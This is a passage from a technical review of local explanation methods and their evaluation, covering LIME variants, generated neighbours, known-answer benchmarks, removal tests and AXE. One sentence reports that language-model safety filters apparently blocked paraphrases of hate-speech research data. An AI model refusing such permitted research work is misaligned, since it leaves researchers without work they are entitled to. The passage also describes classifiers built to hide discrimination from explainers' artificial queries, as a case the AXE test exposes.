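Another of their tests is more informative. It builds a changed case from the tree's counterfactual rule and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The prediction changed 58.8% of the time with LORE and 34.9% with the nearest real records. When Guidotti and colleagues added random cases to the real ones so that both predictions were well represented, the rate rose to 49.4%, which removed about three-fifths of LORE's advantage. About two in five of LORE's own counterfactuals failed to change the prediction.

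### Learning how the features depend on one another

Later work paid more attention to the neighbours themselves. Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, changed LIME's generator so that neighbours follow relationships between features, and kept the rest of LIME the same. Their method, CALIME, first runs a causal discovery algorithm, which tries to infer from data which features influence which others. It then fits a distribution to each feature that has no cause among the others, and a regression that predicts each remaining feature from its causes. To generate a neighbour, CALIME draws new values for some of the features without causes and recalculates the features that depend on them.

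In Cinquini and Guidotti's motivating example, a bank refuses a loan to a 24-year-old customer who has finished high school. LIME may generate a 24-year-old neighbour with a doctorate, which they call implausible because education depends on age. A doctorate at 24 is rare but possible. CALIME excludes it because its regression assigns the education typical for that age, so the exclusion reflects the training data more than what is possible for people.

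A neighbour with typical values can also be far from the case being explained. In another of their toy examples, a customer aged 34 has an education score of 6.5. CALIME changes the age to 32, and the regression then raises the education score to 8, which represents a doctorate. The invented customer may be typical of the data but a poor guide to what the model would do with the original customer.

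Tying features together has another drawback. If CALIME learned from steady-paced boats that the minimum speed follows from the median, it would never generate a fast boat with a slow spell, the case that distinguishes the earlier models *f* and *g*.

The learned relationships may also be wrong, because the discovery algorithm assumes that no hidden factor influences two features at once. In data on genuine and forged banknotes, it inferred that the feature "entropy" causes "variance", which causes "curtosis". All three are measurements of the same digital image, so the image is a hidden common cause that violates the assumption. An expert who writes a constraint by hand can at least explain why it should hold.

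### Measuring realism against the training data

Cinquini and Guidotti measured the realism of their neighbours in several ways, each time by comparing them with the model's training records. The simplest measure is the distance from each neighbour to the nearest training record, averaged over the neighbourhood. This measure can rank an impossible case above a possible one. Suppose the nearest training record is the trawling record of 0.91, 2.37, 2.49 and 2.78 knots. A neighbour with the median lowered to 2.30 knots is impossible, because its median is below its first quartile, yet it is only 0.19 knots away. A neighbour with the third quartile raised to 6 knots is 3.22 knots away, although a boat could produce it by speeding up for the last hour.

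Local outlier factor allows for differences in density across the data by comparing the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its surroundings, and a value near 3 means, roughly, that its surroundings are three times as dense. The boat with the impossible median would probably pass this test too, since it sits among ordinary trawling records. Cinquini and Guidotti averaged the outlier counts from local outlier factor and two other detectors, one based on the angles between a point and the rest of the data and one based on how quickly random splits isolate the point.

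The experiments compared CALIME with LIME and two LIME variants. F-LIME generates cases with a neural network that imitates the data, and D-LIME uses clusters of real records. The models being explained were random forests and neural networks. Each cell below gives the average distance to the nearest training record, then the average outlier count. Lower is better for both.

| Dataset | LIME | CALIME | F-LIME | D-LIME |
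|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.188 / 459 | 0.085 / 236 | 0.109 / 428 | 0.193 / 672 |
| Red wine | 0.234 / 471 | 0.092 / 380 | 0.213 / 400 | 0.207 / 293 |
| Image regions | 0.608 / 794 | 0.487 / 349 | 0.553 / 441 | 0.610 / 597 |
| Breast masses | 0.340 / 453 | 0.298 / 400 | 0.338 / 440 | 0.393 / 490 |

CALIME's neighbours were the closest to the training data on all four datasets and had the fewest outliers on three. This is good evidence that learned relationships keep neighbours near the data. It is little help in judging whether any of the neighbours were impossible, because nobody checked them against a rule.

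On three datasets, D-LIME's neighbours were further from the nearest training record than LIME's randomly generated ones. This is odd, because the distance would be zero if D-LIME's neighbours were training records. D-LIME may have drawn its clusters from records outside the model's training set. In that case, real banknotes and tumours scored as less realistic than invented ones on this measure, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

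CALIME's surrogates also had the best fit on all four datasets. Their R² (the share of variation in the model's answers that the surrogate reproduces) was 0.683 on wine, against 0.489 for LIME, and 0.661 on banknotes, against 0.657. But each surrogate was again tested on neighbours generated by its own method, and CALIME's neighbours vary in fewer independent ways, so a linear formula may fit them more easily. The extra computation also means that CALIME takes about ten times as long as LIME to produce an explanation.

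A more demanding way to measure realism is to train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a random synthetic record a higher "synthetic" score than a random real one. A value of 0.5 means the classifier is guessing, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. The result depends on the classifier. Logistic regression, one of the two that Cinquini and Guidotti used, relies on a weighted sum of the features. If a generator gets every feature's average right but scrambles the combinations, logistic regression can't tell its records from real ones, even when the combinations are impossible.

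Their scores are also hard to interpret. They define the score as one minus the ROC-AUC, so a higher value should mean more realistic neighbours, but they treat lower values as better. On the breast-mass data, LIME scored 0.516 and CALIME 0.244. By the stated definition, the classifiers could not distinguish LIME's neighbours from real records but distinguished CALIME's fairly well. The same doubt applies to a combined score based on statistical comparisons of the neighbours with real records. Unless the published figures were calculated in the opposite way to the stated definition, both measures count against CALIME.

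### Real records in place of invented ones

Bobek and Nalepa designed their explainer, LUX, to rely mainly on real records in order to avoid phantom branches, the parts of a surrogate tree that cover no real data. LUX first selects the training records nearest to the case from each predicted class, so that it has records on both sides of the decision boundary. It then adds more records from around that boundary, followed by any dense cluster in the whole training set that overlaps with the selection. Finally, it generates synthetic cases near records for which the model's prediction is uncertain or which have neighbours of the opposite class.

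Bobek and Nalepa argue for this design because they think domain experts mostly want to know which patterns in the data a model uses. They say artificial cases can't show this, because experts don't know these cases or may dispute that they could exist.

Bobek and Nalepa compared LUX with LORE and two other rule-based explainers, EXPLAN and Anchor, on 57 datasets and ranked the methods on each, with higher ranks for better results. LUX had a mean rank of 3.40 out of 4 for fidelity, ahead of LORE at 2.54, EXPLAN at 2.47 and Anchor at 1.58. For the fidelity of counterfactuals, they compared only LUX, LORE and EXPLAN, which had mean ranks of 2.91, 1.69 and 1.39 out of 3. LUX came first on every dataset for what they call representativeness.

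The last result follows almost automatically from the design, because Bobek and Nalepa measured representativeness by counting phantom branches, which contain no real records, and a tree grown mostly from real records will have few of them. The fidelity results are more interesting because they reverse the outcome of the LORE experiments. Guidotti and colleagues found that trees built from invented cases scored higher than trees built from real ones, but they scored each tree on the neighbours that produced it. When Bobek and Nalepa scored explanations on real datasets, a method based on real records beat LORE. Both findings can be true, since they concern different sets of cases.

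Bobek and Nalepa did not test the claim about experts. The 19 people they recruited to use LUX had basic knowledge of data science but were not experts in any domain the data described. The participants complained that the examples lacked context, such as meaningful feature names. This is evidence that people need to recognise what a case is about, but a plausible invented boat with labelled speeds would meet that need as well as a real one.

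The claim is also stronger than LUX's design supports. LUX needs artificial cases to locate the boundary and moves them in directions suggested by Shapley values, and some ways of calculating those values also query spliced records. In the LORE experiments, the 100 nearest real records performed poorly, which suggests that real data alone are often too sparse.

Unlike generated records, real ones can come with a known outcome, so they are best for showing an expert which kinds of boat the model confuses. But the expert can't use them to answer questions about a possible movement that no recorded boat made.

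### Random neighbours with a stability requirement

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) instead proposes LINEX, a method that keeps unrealistic neighbours but changes how the surrogate uses them. The paper argues that learning to generate realistic cases is resource-intensive and sometimes impossible, and that a suitable fitting procedure may make it unnecessary.

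LINEX resamples the neighbourhood to make two overlapping sets of cases, called environments. Each environment has its own linear model, and the explanation is the sum of the two. LINEX adjusts the models in turn so that the sum fits each model's own environment, and it keeps the size of each model's weights within a fixed limit. If the best-fitting total weight for a feature is positive in one environment and negative in the other, the two models' weights move in opposite directions until both reach the limit, and the total is zero. If both best-fitting weights have the same sign, the total is the one closer to zero. For example, best-fitting weights of 0.8 and −0.3 give 0, where an average would give 0.25, and weights of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.5. The proof of this result assumes that the features vary independently in the neighbourhood, as they do under simple random perturbation but generally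 don't among realistic cases.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested LINEX on two tabular datasets, two image datasets and a set of film reviews. They compared it with methods including MeLIME, which generates realistic neighbours, and MAPLE, which selects them from the training data. One measure was the average difference between the explanations of similar cases. On the IRIS flower measurements, LINEX with random neighbours scored 0.044, much better than MeLIME at 0.219 and MAPLE at 0.261. On a survey of medical expenditure, it scored 0.003, against 0.007 for MAPLE. So the claim that random neighbours can match realistic ones holds for stability, although only these two datasets allowed the comparison. The measure also favours methods that produce small weights, because explanations with small weights can't differ by much.

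The results for faithfulness are less favourable. Infidelity is the average gap between the explanation's prediction and the model's for the case being explained, so it doesn't depend on how a method generates its neighbours. LINEX with random neighbours had higher infidelity than MeLIME or MAPLE on all five datasets. The gap was not much larger than the error margin on three of them, but it was clear on the two image datasets, at 0.186 against 0.100 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 0.149 against 0.001 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). When Dhurandhar and colleagues switched LINEX from random to realistic neighbours, its infidelity fell on every dataset. This is the cleanest comparison in their paper because only the neighbours changed.

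Invariance also can't remove an error that affects all the neighbours, because both environments come from the same neighbourhood. With random neighbours, fitting the earlier model *g* in either environment would give weights of about 4 and −3. LINEX would return these weights very stably, although they depend on mixed cases that include impossible boats.

In LINEX's only trial with experts, a large financial institution used it to explain why a model had flagged invoices as fraudulent. The institution's experts found that 913 of 1,000 explanations made sense, especially in the direction of each feature's effect. For a country index on which low values mean high risk, LINEX usually gave the expected negative weight, while LIME often gave a positive one. The description of the trial doesn't specify whether the neighbours were random or realistic, so the trial can't show which kind experts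 need. But the result makes it harder to believe that experts learn nothing from explanations built on unfamiliar cases.

### Generated faces

Since 2025, several groups have used large generative models to make neighbours for images and text. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) tested *POMELO* on a classifier that predicts hair colour from photographs of celebrities. LIME hides patches of the image, for example by painting them black, whereas POMELO alters the whole face. In one version, a neural network called a normalizing flow converts the photograph into a list of numbers, mixes that list with a random one, and converts the result back into a face. Another adds noise to the photograph and uses a diffusion model to remove it with slight random variations. POMELO then records how much each patch changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fits the surrogate to those amounts.

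Ademi and colleagues measured realism with the Mahalanobis distance. They ran each image through a neural network and measured how far the network's internal representation of it lay from those of 30,000 training images, adjusting for how much the training representations varied in each direction. Real photographs not used for training scored 413, the diffusion model's faces 415 and the flow's 398. Faces with black patches scored 717. CIFAR-10 photographs of unrelated subjects scored 640, so by this measure they were closer to the celebrity portraits than the patched faces were.

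The flow's faces scored as more realistic than real faces, which is a reason to doubt the measure. It gives better scores to faces closer to the centre of the training data, so an average face scores better than an unusual real one.

The black patches distorted the classifier's output. It labelled a disproportionate number of the patched images as having black hair, presumably because it treated the patches as hair. These unrealistic images therefore changed the explanation, a problem that realistic neighbours avoid.

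But realistic neighbours also reproduce correlations in the data. Ademi and colleagues point out that if every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the generator would always change hair and eyes together, and POMELO would highlight both, even if the classifier used only hair. Conditional Shapley values behave the same way, with the same benefits and drawbacks.

A common test of faithfulness removes the most important pixels first and records how quickly the prediction changes. The test has to replace those pixels with something, and Ademi and colleagues tried black, grey, blurring, the average colour and new content from a generative model. Their most useful finding for comparing ways to generate neighbours is that each did best when the test replaced pixels in the matching way. Ademi and colleagues therefore drew no firm conclusions from the test. The tabular comparisons show the same pattern,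 with LORE doing best on its own neighbours and LUX on real records.

### Rewriting sentences with a language model

LIME generates neighbours by deleting words, which can turn "the movie was bad" into "movie bad". LLiMe, which Angiulli and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model to paraphrase the sentence instead. A paraphrase reads well, but it may change the vocabulary, grammar and tone together, so nobody can tell which change affected the prediction.

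In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the fluency and recover the control. LIME-LLM selects a set of words to mask and asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, to fill the gaps without changing any other word. Each mask is unique and produces exactly one new sentence. The language model has to keep the original label in half of the 20 sentences and push the other half towards a different label, where the prompt forbids synonyms for important words. Given "the film was terrible" with the last word masked, it might write "dreadful" to keep the label and "wonderful" to change it. LIME-LLM then fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs, much as LIME does.

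Mihaila and colleagues used 50 correctly classified sentences from each of three datasets: SST-2 (positive and negative film reviews), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). They compared the explanations with the words that people had highlighted as the reason for each label, so the results measure agreement with people, not faithfulness to the classifier. The ROC-AUC below is the probability that a highlighted word receives a higher score than an unhighlighted one. Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing groups of words, and Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's internal gradients.

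| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM had the highest score on each dataset, and Mihaila and colleagues report improvements over LIME of 34% to 135%. Those percentages are misleading because LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA, far below the 0.5 that random guessing would give. Mihaila and colleagues explain that broken sentences provide no signal about grammar, but without any signal the score would be near 0.5. A score of 0.255 means that LIME consistently ranked the highlighted words near the bottom. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both better than LIME-LLM. The weights may have had the wrong sign, for instance because they referred to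 the opposite class. Until someone explains this result, the comparison with LIME can't show that fluent neighbours are better.

The comparison with LLiMe has a similar weakness. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the 50 HateXplain sentences, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases, so only about seven sentences remain. On CoLA, reversing LLiMe's ranking would give a score of 0.609, slightly above LIME-LLM's.

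LIME-LLM has only a modest lead over Partition SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which are more credible baselines. On SST-2, it beat Integrated Gradients by only 0.016, with 50 sentences. The order also changes when the methods are compared by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on whether the top-ranked words are the highlighted ones. By that measure, Integrated Gradients was ahead on SST-2 (0.483 against 0.425) and very slightly ahead on HateXplain, while LIME-LLM was ahead on CoLA (0.457 against 0.402).

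Mihaila and colleagues describe their neighbours as lying on the data manifold, but neither of these measures tests this. A fluent sentence may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. It is closer to domain-plausible in the ordinary sense, since any competent reader would accept it as a sentence. Fluency is a less reliable sign of plausibility for CoLA, because a neighbour of an ungrammatical sentence may have to be ungrammatical too.

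LIME-LLM also builds in expectations about which words matter. To change the label, it preferentially masks words that are likely to be important, such as strong expressions of feeling. This soft constraint could hide a classifier's reliance on a word such as "film", much as in the earlier newsgroup example. The explanation would then agree with the human rationales partly because the language model and the human readers associate the same words with negative reviews.

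Some evidence suggests that the choice of language model matters. When GPT-4.1 wrote the neighbours instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on SST-2 and from 0.626 to 0.550 on HateXplain. Both of the lower scores are below those of Integrated Gradients. The classifier was the same throughout, so at least part of the content of these explanations comes from the language model that wrote the neighbours.

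## Automatic tests of explanations on synthetic and real data

A score computed on the neighbours that an explanation method itself uses tends to favour that method, so researchers have looked for tests that don't depend on where an explanation came from. Some tests compare the explanation with a known answer built into the data. Others delete the features identified as important and measure how the prediction changes, or check whether those features predict the model's outputs on real records. None of these tests needs human judges, but they need different data, and synthetic cases that follow the domain's rules suit some of them better than others.

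### Benchmarks with a known answer

In a known-answer benchmark, a researcher draws random cases, labels them with a formula, trains a model on them and explains the model's predictions. The explanations score well if they match the formula.

Even for a linear formula, someone has to decide what a matching explanation looks like. Suppose the label is positive when 2*x*₀ − *x*₁ is above zero. Across the dataset, *x*₀ averages 0 and *x*₁ averages −2. The case to explain is (1, −3), which has a score of 2 + 3 = 5. There are at least three reasonable answers:

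| What the answer describes | *x*₀ | *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the score when the feature rises by one | 2 | −1 |
| The feature's own term in the sum | 2 | 3 |
| That term minus its average over the dataset | 2 | 1 |

The last row is the interventional Shapley value. A benchmark that uses the first row as ground truth will penalize a Shapley value even when it is calculated correctly. The more important feature is *x*₁ in the second row and *x*₀ in the other two.

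*Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2021) proposed a family of benchmarks that includes SenecaRC, which allows formulas with squares, sines and other curves. SenecaRC takes as the correct explanation the formula's derivative at the point on the decision boundary closest to the case. For the formula *x*₀² − *x*₁ and the case (3, 0), the closest boundary point is (1, 1), where the derivative is (2, −1). At the case itself, the derivative is (6, −1). SenecaRC's answer therefore describes the direction of the nearest boundary, which is more useful for changing the prediction than for understanding how the model scored this case.

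The result also depends on how agreement is measured. If the right answer is (5, 4), the explanation (4, 5) is close but puts the features in the wrong order, while (9, 1) has the right order but is much further away. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, prefers rank-based measures for tabular data, because users usually see features sorted by importance. Rahnama is right that measures can disagree, but the paper's own numerical example doesn't show it, because the same explanation is closer to the truth on all three measures considered.

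### When the model has not learned the formula

A model can produce the same labels as the formula after learning something else. A faithful explanation describes what the model learned, so it will then differ from the formula.

Rahnama calls this the blame problem, because nobody can tell from a bad score whether the explanation or the model is at fault. For instance, a researcher might score steady-paced boats by their median speed alone and end up with the earlier model *g*, which gives the right score for every boat in the data. Interventional Shapley values of (4, −3) would describe *g* correctly, but the benchmark's reference answer would be (1, 0), so they would count as an error.

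Rahnama found a fault in OpenXAI, a published benchmark for explanations. Its synthetic data includes clusters of points, each with a list of the features that are supposed to matter there. Rahnama plotted the decisions of a small neural network trained on four such clusters. For one cluster, the list omitted the horizontal feature, although the nearest part of the network's decision boundary separated the classes by that feature.

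The blame problem also affects tests of stability, which compare the explanation of a case with that of a slightly altered copy. If the case lies near the decision boundary, a small change may alter the model's behaviour a lot, and a faithful explanation should change too. These tests also need a definition of "similar". *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects to taking similar cases from the training data, because this assumes that the dataset is clean and that the model has learned its distribution perfectly. It proposes to synthesise them with a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to imitate data. The network can fill gaps between records, but it usually learns from a dataset too, so its cases may still break the rules of the domain.

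Another test compares a model's explanations before and after its weights are randomised, which should change the explanations. Rahnama objects that the randomised model may still work, citing evidence that neural networks can memorise random labels. That evidence is weak here because those networks were trained on the random labels, while the model in this test is not retrained after its weights are randomised. Tests with people have a similar weakness, since participants may fail to predict a model's answers because they lack domain knowledge.

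According to Rahnama, the exception is a test on a model simple enough that the correct explanation can be read from the model itself. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a sum of terms, one for each feature, so the researcher can compare the explanation with the fitted model's terms. If the explanation is meant to report those terms, any mismatch is an error in the explanation. However, a method may explain logistic regressions well and still fail on the complicated models for which people need explanations.

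The blame problem doesn't apply to Guidotti's method as originally intended. teex is a software library for testing explanations, and its documentation, *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, says that Guidotti designed the method to generate transparent classifiers rather than training data. If the classifier under test is the formula itself, there is no second model to blame. The problem arises when someone uses the formula to label data and trains another model on them. Rahnama did this by training a logistic regression on 1,000 noisy cases from 2*x*₀ − *x*₁, and gave the SenecaRC answer as (1, −1). The formula's derivative is (2, −1), so the published answer gives the two features equal importance when the formula doesn't.

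*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) uses trained models and is fully exposed to the problem. Moustafa wrote 12 rules for labelling data, ranging from a straight line in one feature to two interlocking half-moons. Each dataset has 10,000 rows and 48 features drawn from bell curves, and different rules label different groups of rows. The dataset records which rule and features produced each label. Moustafa generated 4,082 datasets from combinations of the rules, trained a standard model such as a random forest on each, and kept 11 that ranged from the easiest for the model to the hardest.

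The Explainability Fidelity Assessor (XFA) then scores an explanation on how many of the true features it finds, how few false ones it adds, and whether it ranks them correctly. The paper defines the second measure in two incompatible ways. Suppose a rule uses two of 48 features and the explanation lists four, including both of those. One definition gives 50%, because half of the listed features are right. The other gives about 96%, because the explanation leaves out 44 of the 46 irrelevant features.

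Moustafa checked XFA by introducing controlled errors into the recorded answers and reports that the score behaved as intended. This shows that XFA detects departures from the recorded answer, but not that the models learned the rules. XFA gives the most weight to the hardest datasets, which are those where the model performed worst and so is least likely to have learned the rules. Moustafa also compared LIME with Anchor, a rule-based method, and reports that their scores differed and that the complexity of the data affected them. The paper gives no figures for either method, so it provides no evidence about which is better.

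Domain-plausible cases could easily replace Moustafa's bell curves, and they could also reduce the blame problem. A formula can label any case, including possible cases missing from the training data. A researcher who scores boats by median speed can generate a fast boat that slows down, and check the model on it before testing any explanation. The formula and *g* disagree about this boat, so the researcher would know from the check that the model had learned something other than the formula. A few such checks can rule out many alternatives, though they can't prove that a model has learned the formula.

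### Lesions planted in brain scans

Some benchmarks plant a known sign in real data instead of inventing the whole case. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) does this with brain scans. It makes lesion shapes by smoothing random noise and places three to five of them, without overlap, at random locations in a slice of a real scan. The lesions in a slice are either all regular or all irregular, and the model has to identify which. The benchmark stores the exact lesion pixels as the right answer for the explanation.

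The two classes differ in compactness, which is usually calculated as 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter. Regular lesions must score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. By that formula, a circle scores 1, a square scores 0.79, and a strip eight times as long as it is wide scores 0.31. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, reports that the scans came from 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37.

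This design reduces the blame problem. The lesions are the only planted difference between the classes, so a model that classifies new scans accurately almost certainly uses lesion pixels. But it doesn't have to use all of them, because every lesion in a slice is of the same type and the edge of one may be enough. In that case, a faithful explanation would highlight that edge and miss most of the stored pixels.

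A good model may also use pixels outside the lesions. Suppose one pixel records lesion plus tissue brightness and another records only the tissue brightness. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the lesion, so the second pixel helps the model even though it contains no information about the class by itself. Statisticians call such a pixel a suppressor variable. The 2023 paper warns that explanation methods often mistake suppressors for features that depend on the class. Highlighting a suppressor is an error if the explanation should locate the lesion, but not if it should show what the model uses.

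DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, makes a related distinction in its catalogue of evaluation methods. A reference answer can test an explanation's faithfulness if it follows uniquely from how the data were generated, while one based on human judgement tests plausibility. Outlines that radiologists draw on real scans would test plausibility, because a model may have learned to use something else in the image.

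Scans can look realistic without being domain-plausible. According to *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform that includes the same kind of images, the lesions look like white matter hyperintensities, which are important markers of the ageing brain and age-related disease. But the brains belong to healthy people under 40, and the lesions appear at random locations. A radiologist might accept the brain and the lesions separately but doubt the combination. Scans of older people, with lesions placed according to radiologists' rules, would be more plausible and could have equally exact answers.

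### Deleting the important features

A removal test needs no planted answer. The Deletion test, the kind Ademi and colleagues ran, replaces the most important pixels with a filler first, and a faster fall in the prediction is better. The Insertion test starts with an image of only filler and restores the most important pixels first, so a faster rise is better. Both can use ordinary images without labels because they track only the model's prediction.

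The choice of filler can change which input an explanation should name first, even for the linear formula above. In the case (1, −3), replacing *x*₀ with zero lowers the score from 5 to 3, and replacing *x*₁ with zero lowers it to 2, so *x*₁ should come first. With the dataset averages as filler, replacing *x*₀ still gives 3, but replacing *x*₁ gives 4, so *x*₀ should come first.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, a filler of zeros gives the best scores to methods that account for both a feature's weight and its value, such as Integrated Gradients, while random noise favours methods based on the weight alone. They also ran the Deletion test on more than 15 explanation methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image classifier, and the methods' ranking depended heavily on the filler. This agrees with Ademi and colleagues'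 earlier finding that ways of generating neighbours did best when the test used a matching filler.

Removal also creates unrealistic inputs. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) altered randomly chosen pixels, and the classifiers changed their predictions even though most of the content was still visible. The classifiers labelled other altered photographs "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain". So a drop in the prediction score may mean that the deleted pixels were important, or only that the image has become unrealistic.

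A plain filler isn't neutral either. When Picard and colleagues gave the model images made entirely of filler, it confidently assigned most of them to some class. They also measured how far each altered image lay from the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. On average, 80% of the Insertion score came from images classed as outside the training distribution, while most of the Deletion score came from images closer to it. Insertion ranked methods more consistently across fillers, but probably because it gives a high score to any method that quickly restores a recognisable image.

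Rahnama uses a photograph of an indigo bunting to argue that the blame problem affects removal tests too. LIME marks the bird's body as important, but the model still predicts a bird after the body is deleted. Rahnama says the test wrongly counts the model's bad prediction against LIME. But this assumes that the model was using the body. If it was recognising birds from the branch and the background, LIME was wrong and the test was right. The example does show that the test result alone can't show whether the model was using the body.

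### Retraining and realistic infilling

One remedy is to let the model get used to the filler. ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, works as follows:

1. Explain the model's prediction for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most important pixels in each image with filler.
3. Train a new model on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A large fall suggests that the explanations found important pixels.

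The new model is trained on data that contains the filler, so unusual filler values should matter much less. But the test now measures this new model, which may have learned to use different features. If every boat keeps a steady pace, a new model trained without the median speed can do just as well using the minimum. ROAR would then rate the median as unimportant, even for the earlier model *f*, which uses nothing else. Training a new model for every method and every level of deletion also takes a lot of computation.

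Retraining also has a subtler fault, because the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) explains. If an explanation outlines a bird exactly, deleting that area leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new model can learn to recognise. A later test called ROAD addresses this by filling in the missing pixels instead of retraining. The 2026 paper also avoids retraining. It regenerates the input after a deletion and compares the result with that of deleting the same number of items at random.

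Generative models can make the replacement look realistic. Cohen and colleagues take the classifier's second most likely class, cover between 10% and 50% of the image in order of importance, and use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill the gap with that class. The explanation is given credit only if the prediction changes to the second class, and the amount depends on whether the new prediction relies on the repainted patches or on areas that already supported that class.

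They judged their test by how well it separated real explanation methods from random maps, where a larger gap is better. For the VGG classifier, the gap was 0.55 with repainting, 0.42 with blurring and 0.18 with deletion. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, blurring did about as well as repainting. A large gap shows that the test can reject random maps, which is a minimal requirement, but it is weaker evidence that the test ranks the real methods correctly.

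This ranking may partly reflect what Stable Diffusion can generate. Earlier tests ranked SmoothGrad first among explanations of convolutional networks, but the repainting test ranked methods such as GradCAM higher. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad benefited from unrealistic inputs in the earlier tests because its maps are scattered. But they also say the generator handles isolated pixels poorly, so it may be unable to paint a convincing second object into scattered gaps. Repainting is also slow, and the test can use only some images, because the generator could reliably produce only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for two of the classifiers.

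A more basic problem is that realistic infilling may put the deleted information back. Picard and colleagues describe a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation marks the snow, the test deletes it, and the generator fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the picture suggests it. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct explanation fails the test. They instead search for an image that produces zero activity in the model's last internal layer and use it as filler. This removes more information at the same level of realism, but every model needs a different filler, and an expert couldn't judge whether it was sensible.

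Domain rules cause the same problem in tables. In the earlier trawling record, the speed-order rule keeps any replacement for the median within 0.29 knots of the true value, so the prediction will probably stay the same even if the model relies entirely on the median. A test could replace all four speeds at once with those of another possible boat, but then the result wouldn't show which speed mattered. Requiring domain-plausible cases can therefore keep a removal test from creating impossible boats, but it also limits how much information the test can remove.

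### Predicting the model's output from real records

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid altered inputs altogether. Their test, AXE, measures whether the features named by an explanation are enough to predict the model's outputs on real records:

1. Take the *n* features with the largest weights in the explanation, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the *k* records in the dataset that are most similar to the case on those features alone.
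3. Use the model's predictions for those records to guess its prediction for the case.
4. Repeat for every case and report how often the guess is right.

In one example, Rawal and colleagues used four features and five neighbours to compare four explanations of a diabetes prediction. SHAP (the best-known software for Shapley values) scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. Each score appears to be the share of the five neighbours that had the same prediction as the patient.

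AXE follows three principles. An evaluation should allow different cases to have different explanations, and it should take account of which model is being explained. The third, on-manifold evaluation, is that the model's behaviour away from the data should not affect the score. One argument for this is that if a test scores explanations by their errors on a synthetic neighbourhood, the explanation that minimises those errors gets the best score by definition. That explanation is LIME for one choice of neighbourhood and SHAP for another. The argument also applies to neighbours that obey expert rules, since a test based on them would favour an explainer fitted to the same kind of neighbours.

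Rawal and colleagues tested AXE against an attack that hides discrimination. The attacked model uses race or sex to make decisions about real people, but responds to the artificial queries of LIME or SHAP as if it used a harmless feature. The researchers made explanations by hand that named either the protected feature or a harmless decoy as most important, and checked whether AXE, PGI and PGU correctly scored the explanation naming the protected feature higher. PGI measures how much altering the most important features changes the output, and PGU does the same for the least important ones.

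AXE passed all ten comparisons, while PGI failed three and PGU failed seven. For example, AXE scored the honest explanation 1.00 and the decoy 0.68 for the model built to fool LIME on the lending data. These results are good evidence that real records help expose a model that behaves differently on artificial ones. They are less informative about ordinary models, where the competing features may all be related to the prediction.

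AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses the feature, which is a serious limitation for ordinary models. If all boats keep a steady pace, the minimum speed predicts *f*'s output perfectly, so AXE gives it the highest score even though *f* doesn't use it. Conditional Shapley values give credit in a similar way. AXE also doesn't account for signs, so reversing every sign in an explanation wouldn't change its score.

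In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (January 2026) applied the argument to groups of models that perform about equally well. They point out that comparing only the order or signs of the features can't distinguish a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 from one with 0.5 and 0.3. The paper adds an argument but no new evidence, since it reprints the results of the 2025 attack experiment.

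Rawal and colleagues want explanations to reveal when models reach similar predictions by different mechanisms. AXE can help only if some of the predictions differ, because all it receives from the model is its predictions on the dataset. Any explanation therefore gets the same score for two models that agree on every record, as *f* and *g* do.

AXE is nevertheless the easiest of these tests to run on domain-plausible synthetic data, because it needs the model's predictions but not the true outcomes. Suppose a researcher adds fast boats with a slow spell to the steady fast and steady slow ones, with equal numbers of all three, and *f* classifies them all. The median speed still predicts every classification, but the minimum speed now predicts only two-thirds of them, because a boat with a slow minimum can be travelling or fishing. AXE would correctly rank the median above the minimum, which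 it couldn't do with the original records.

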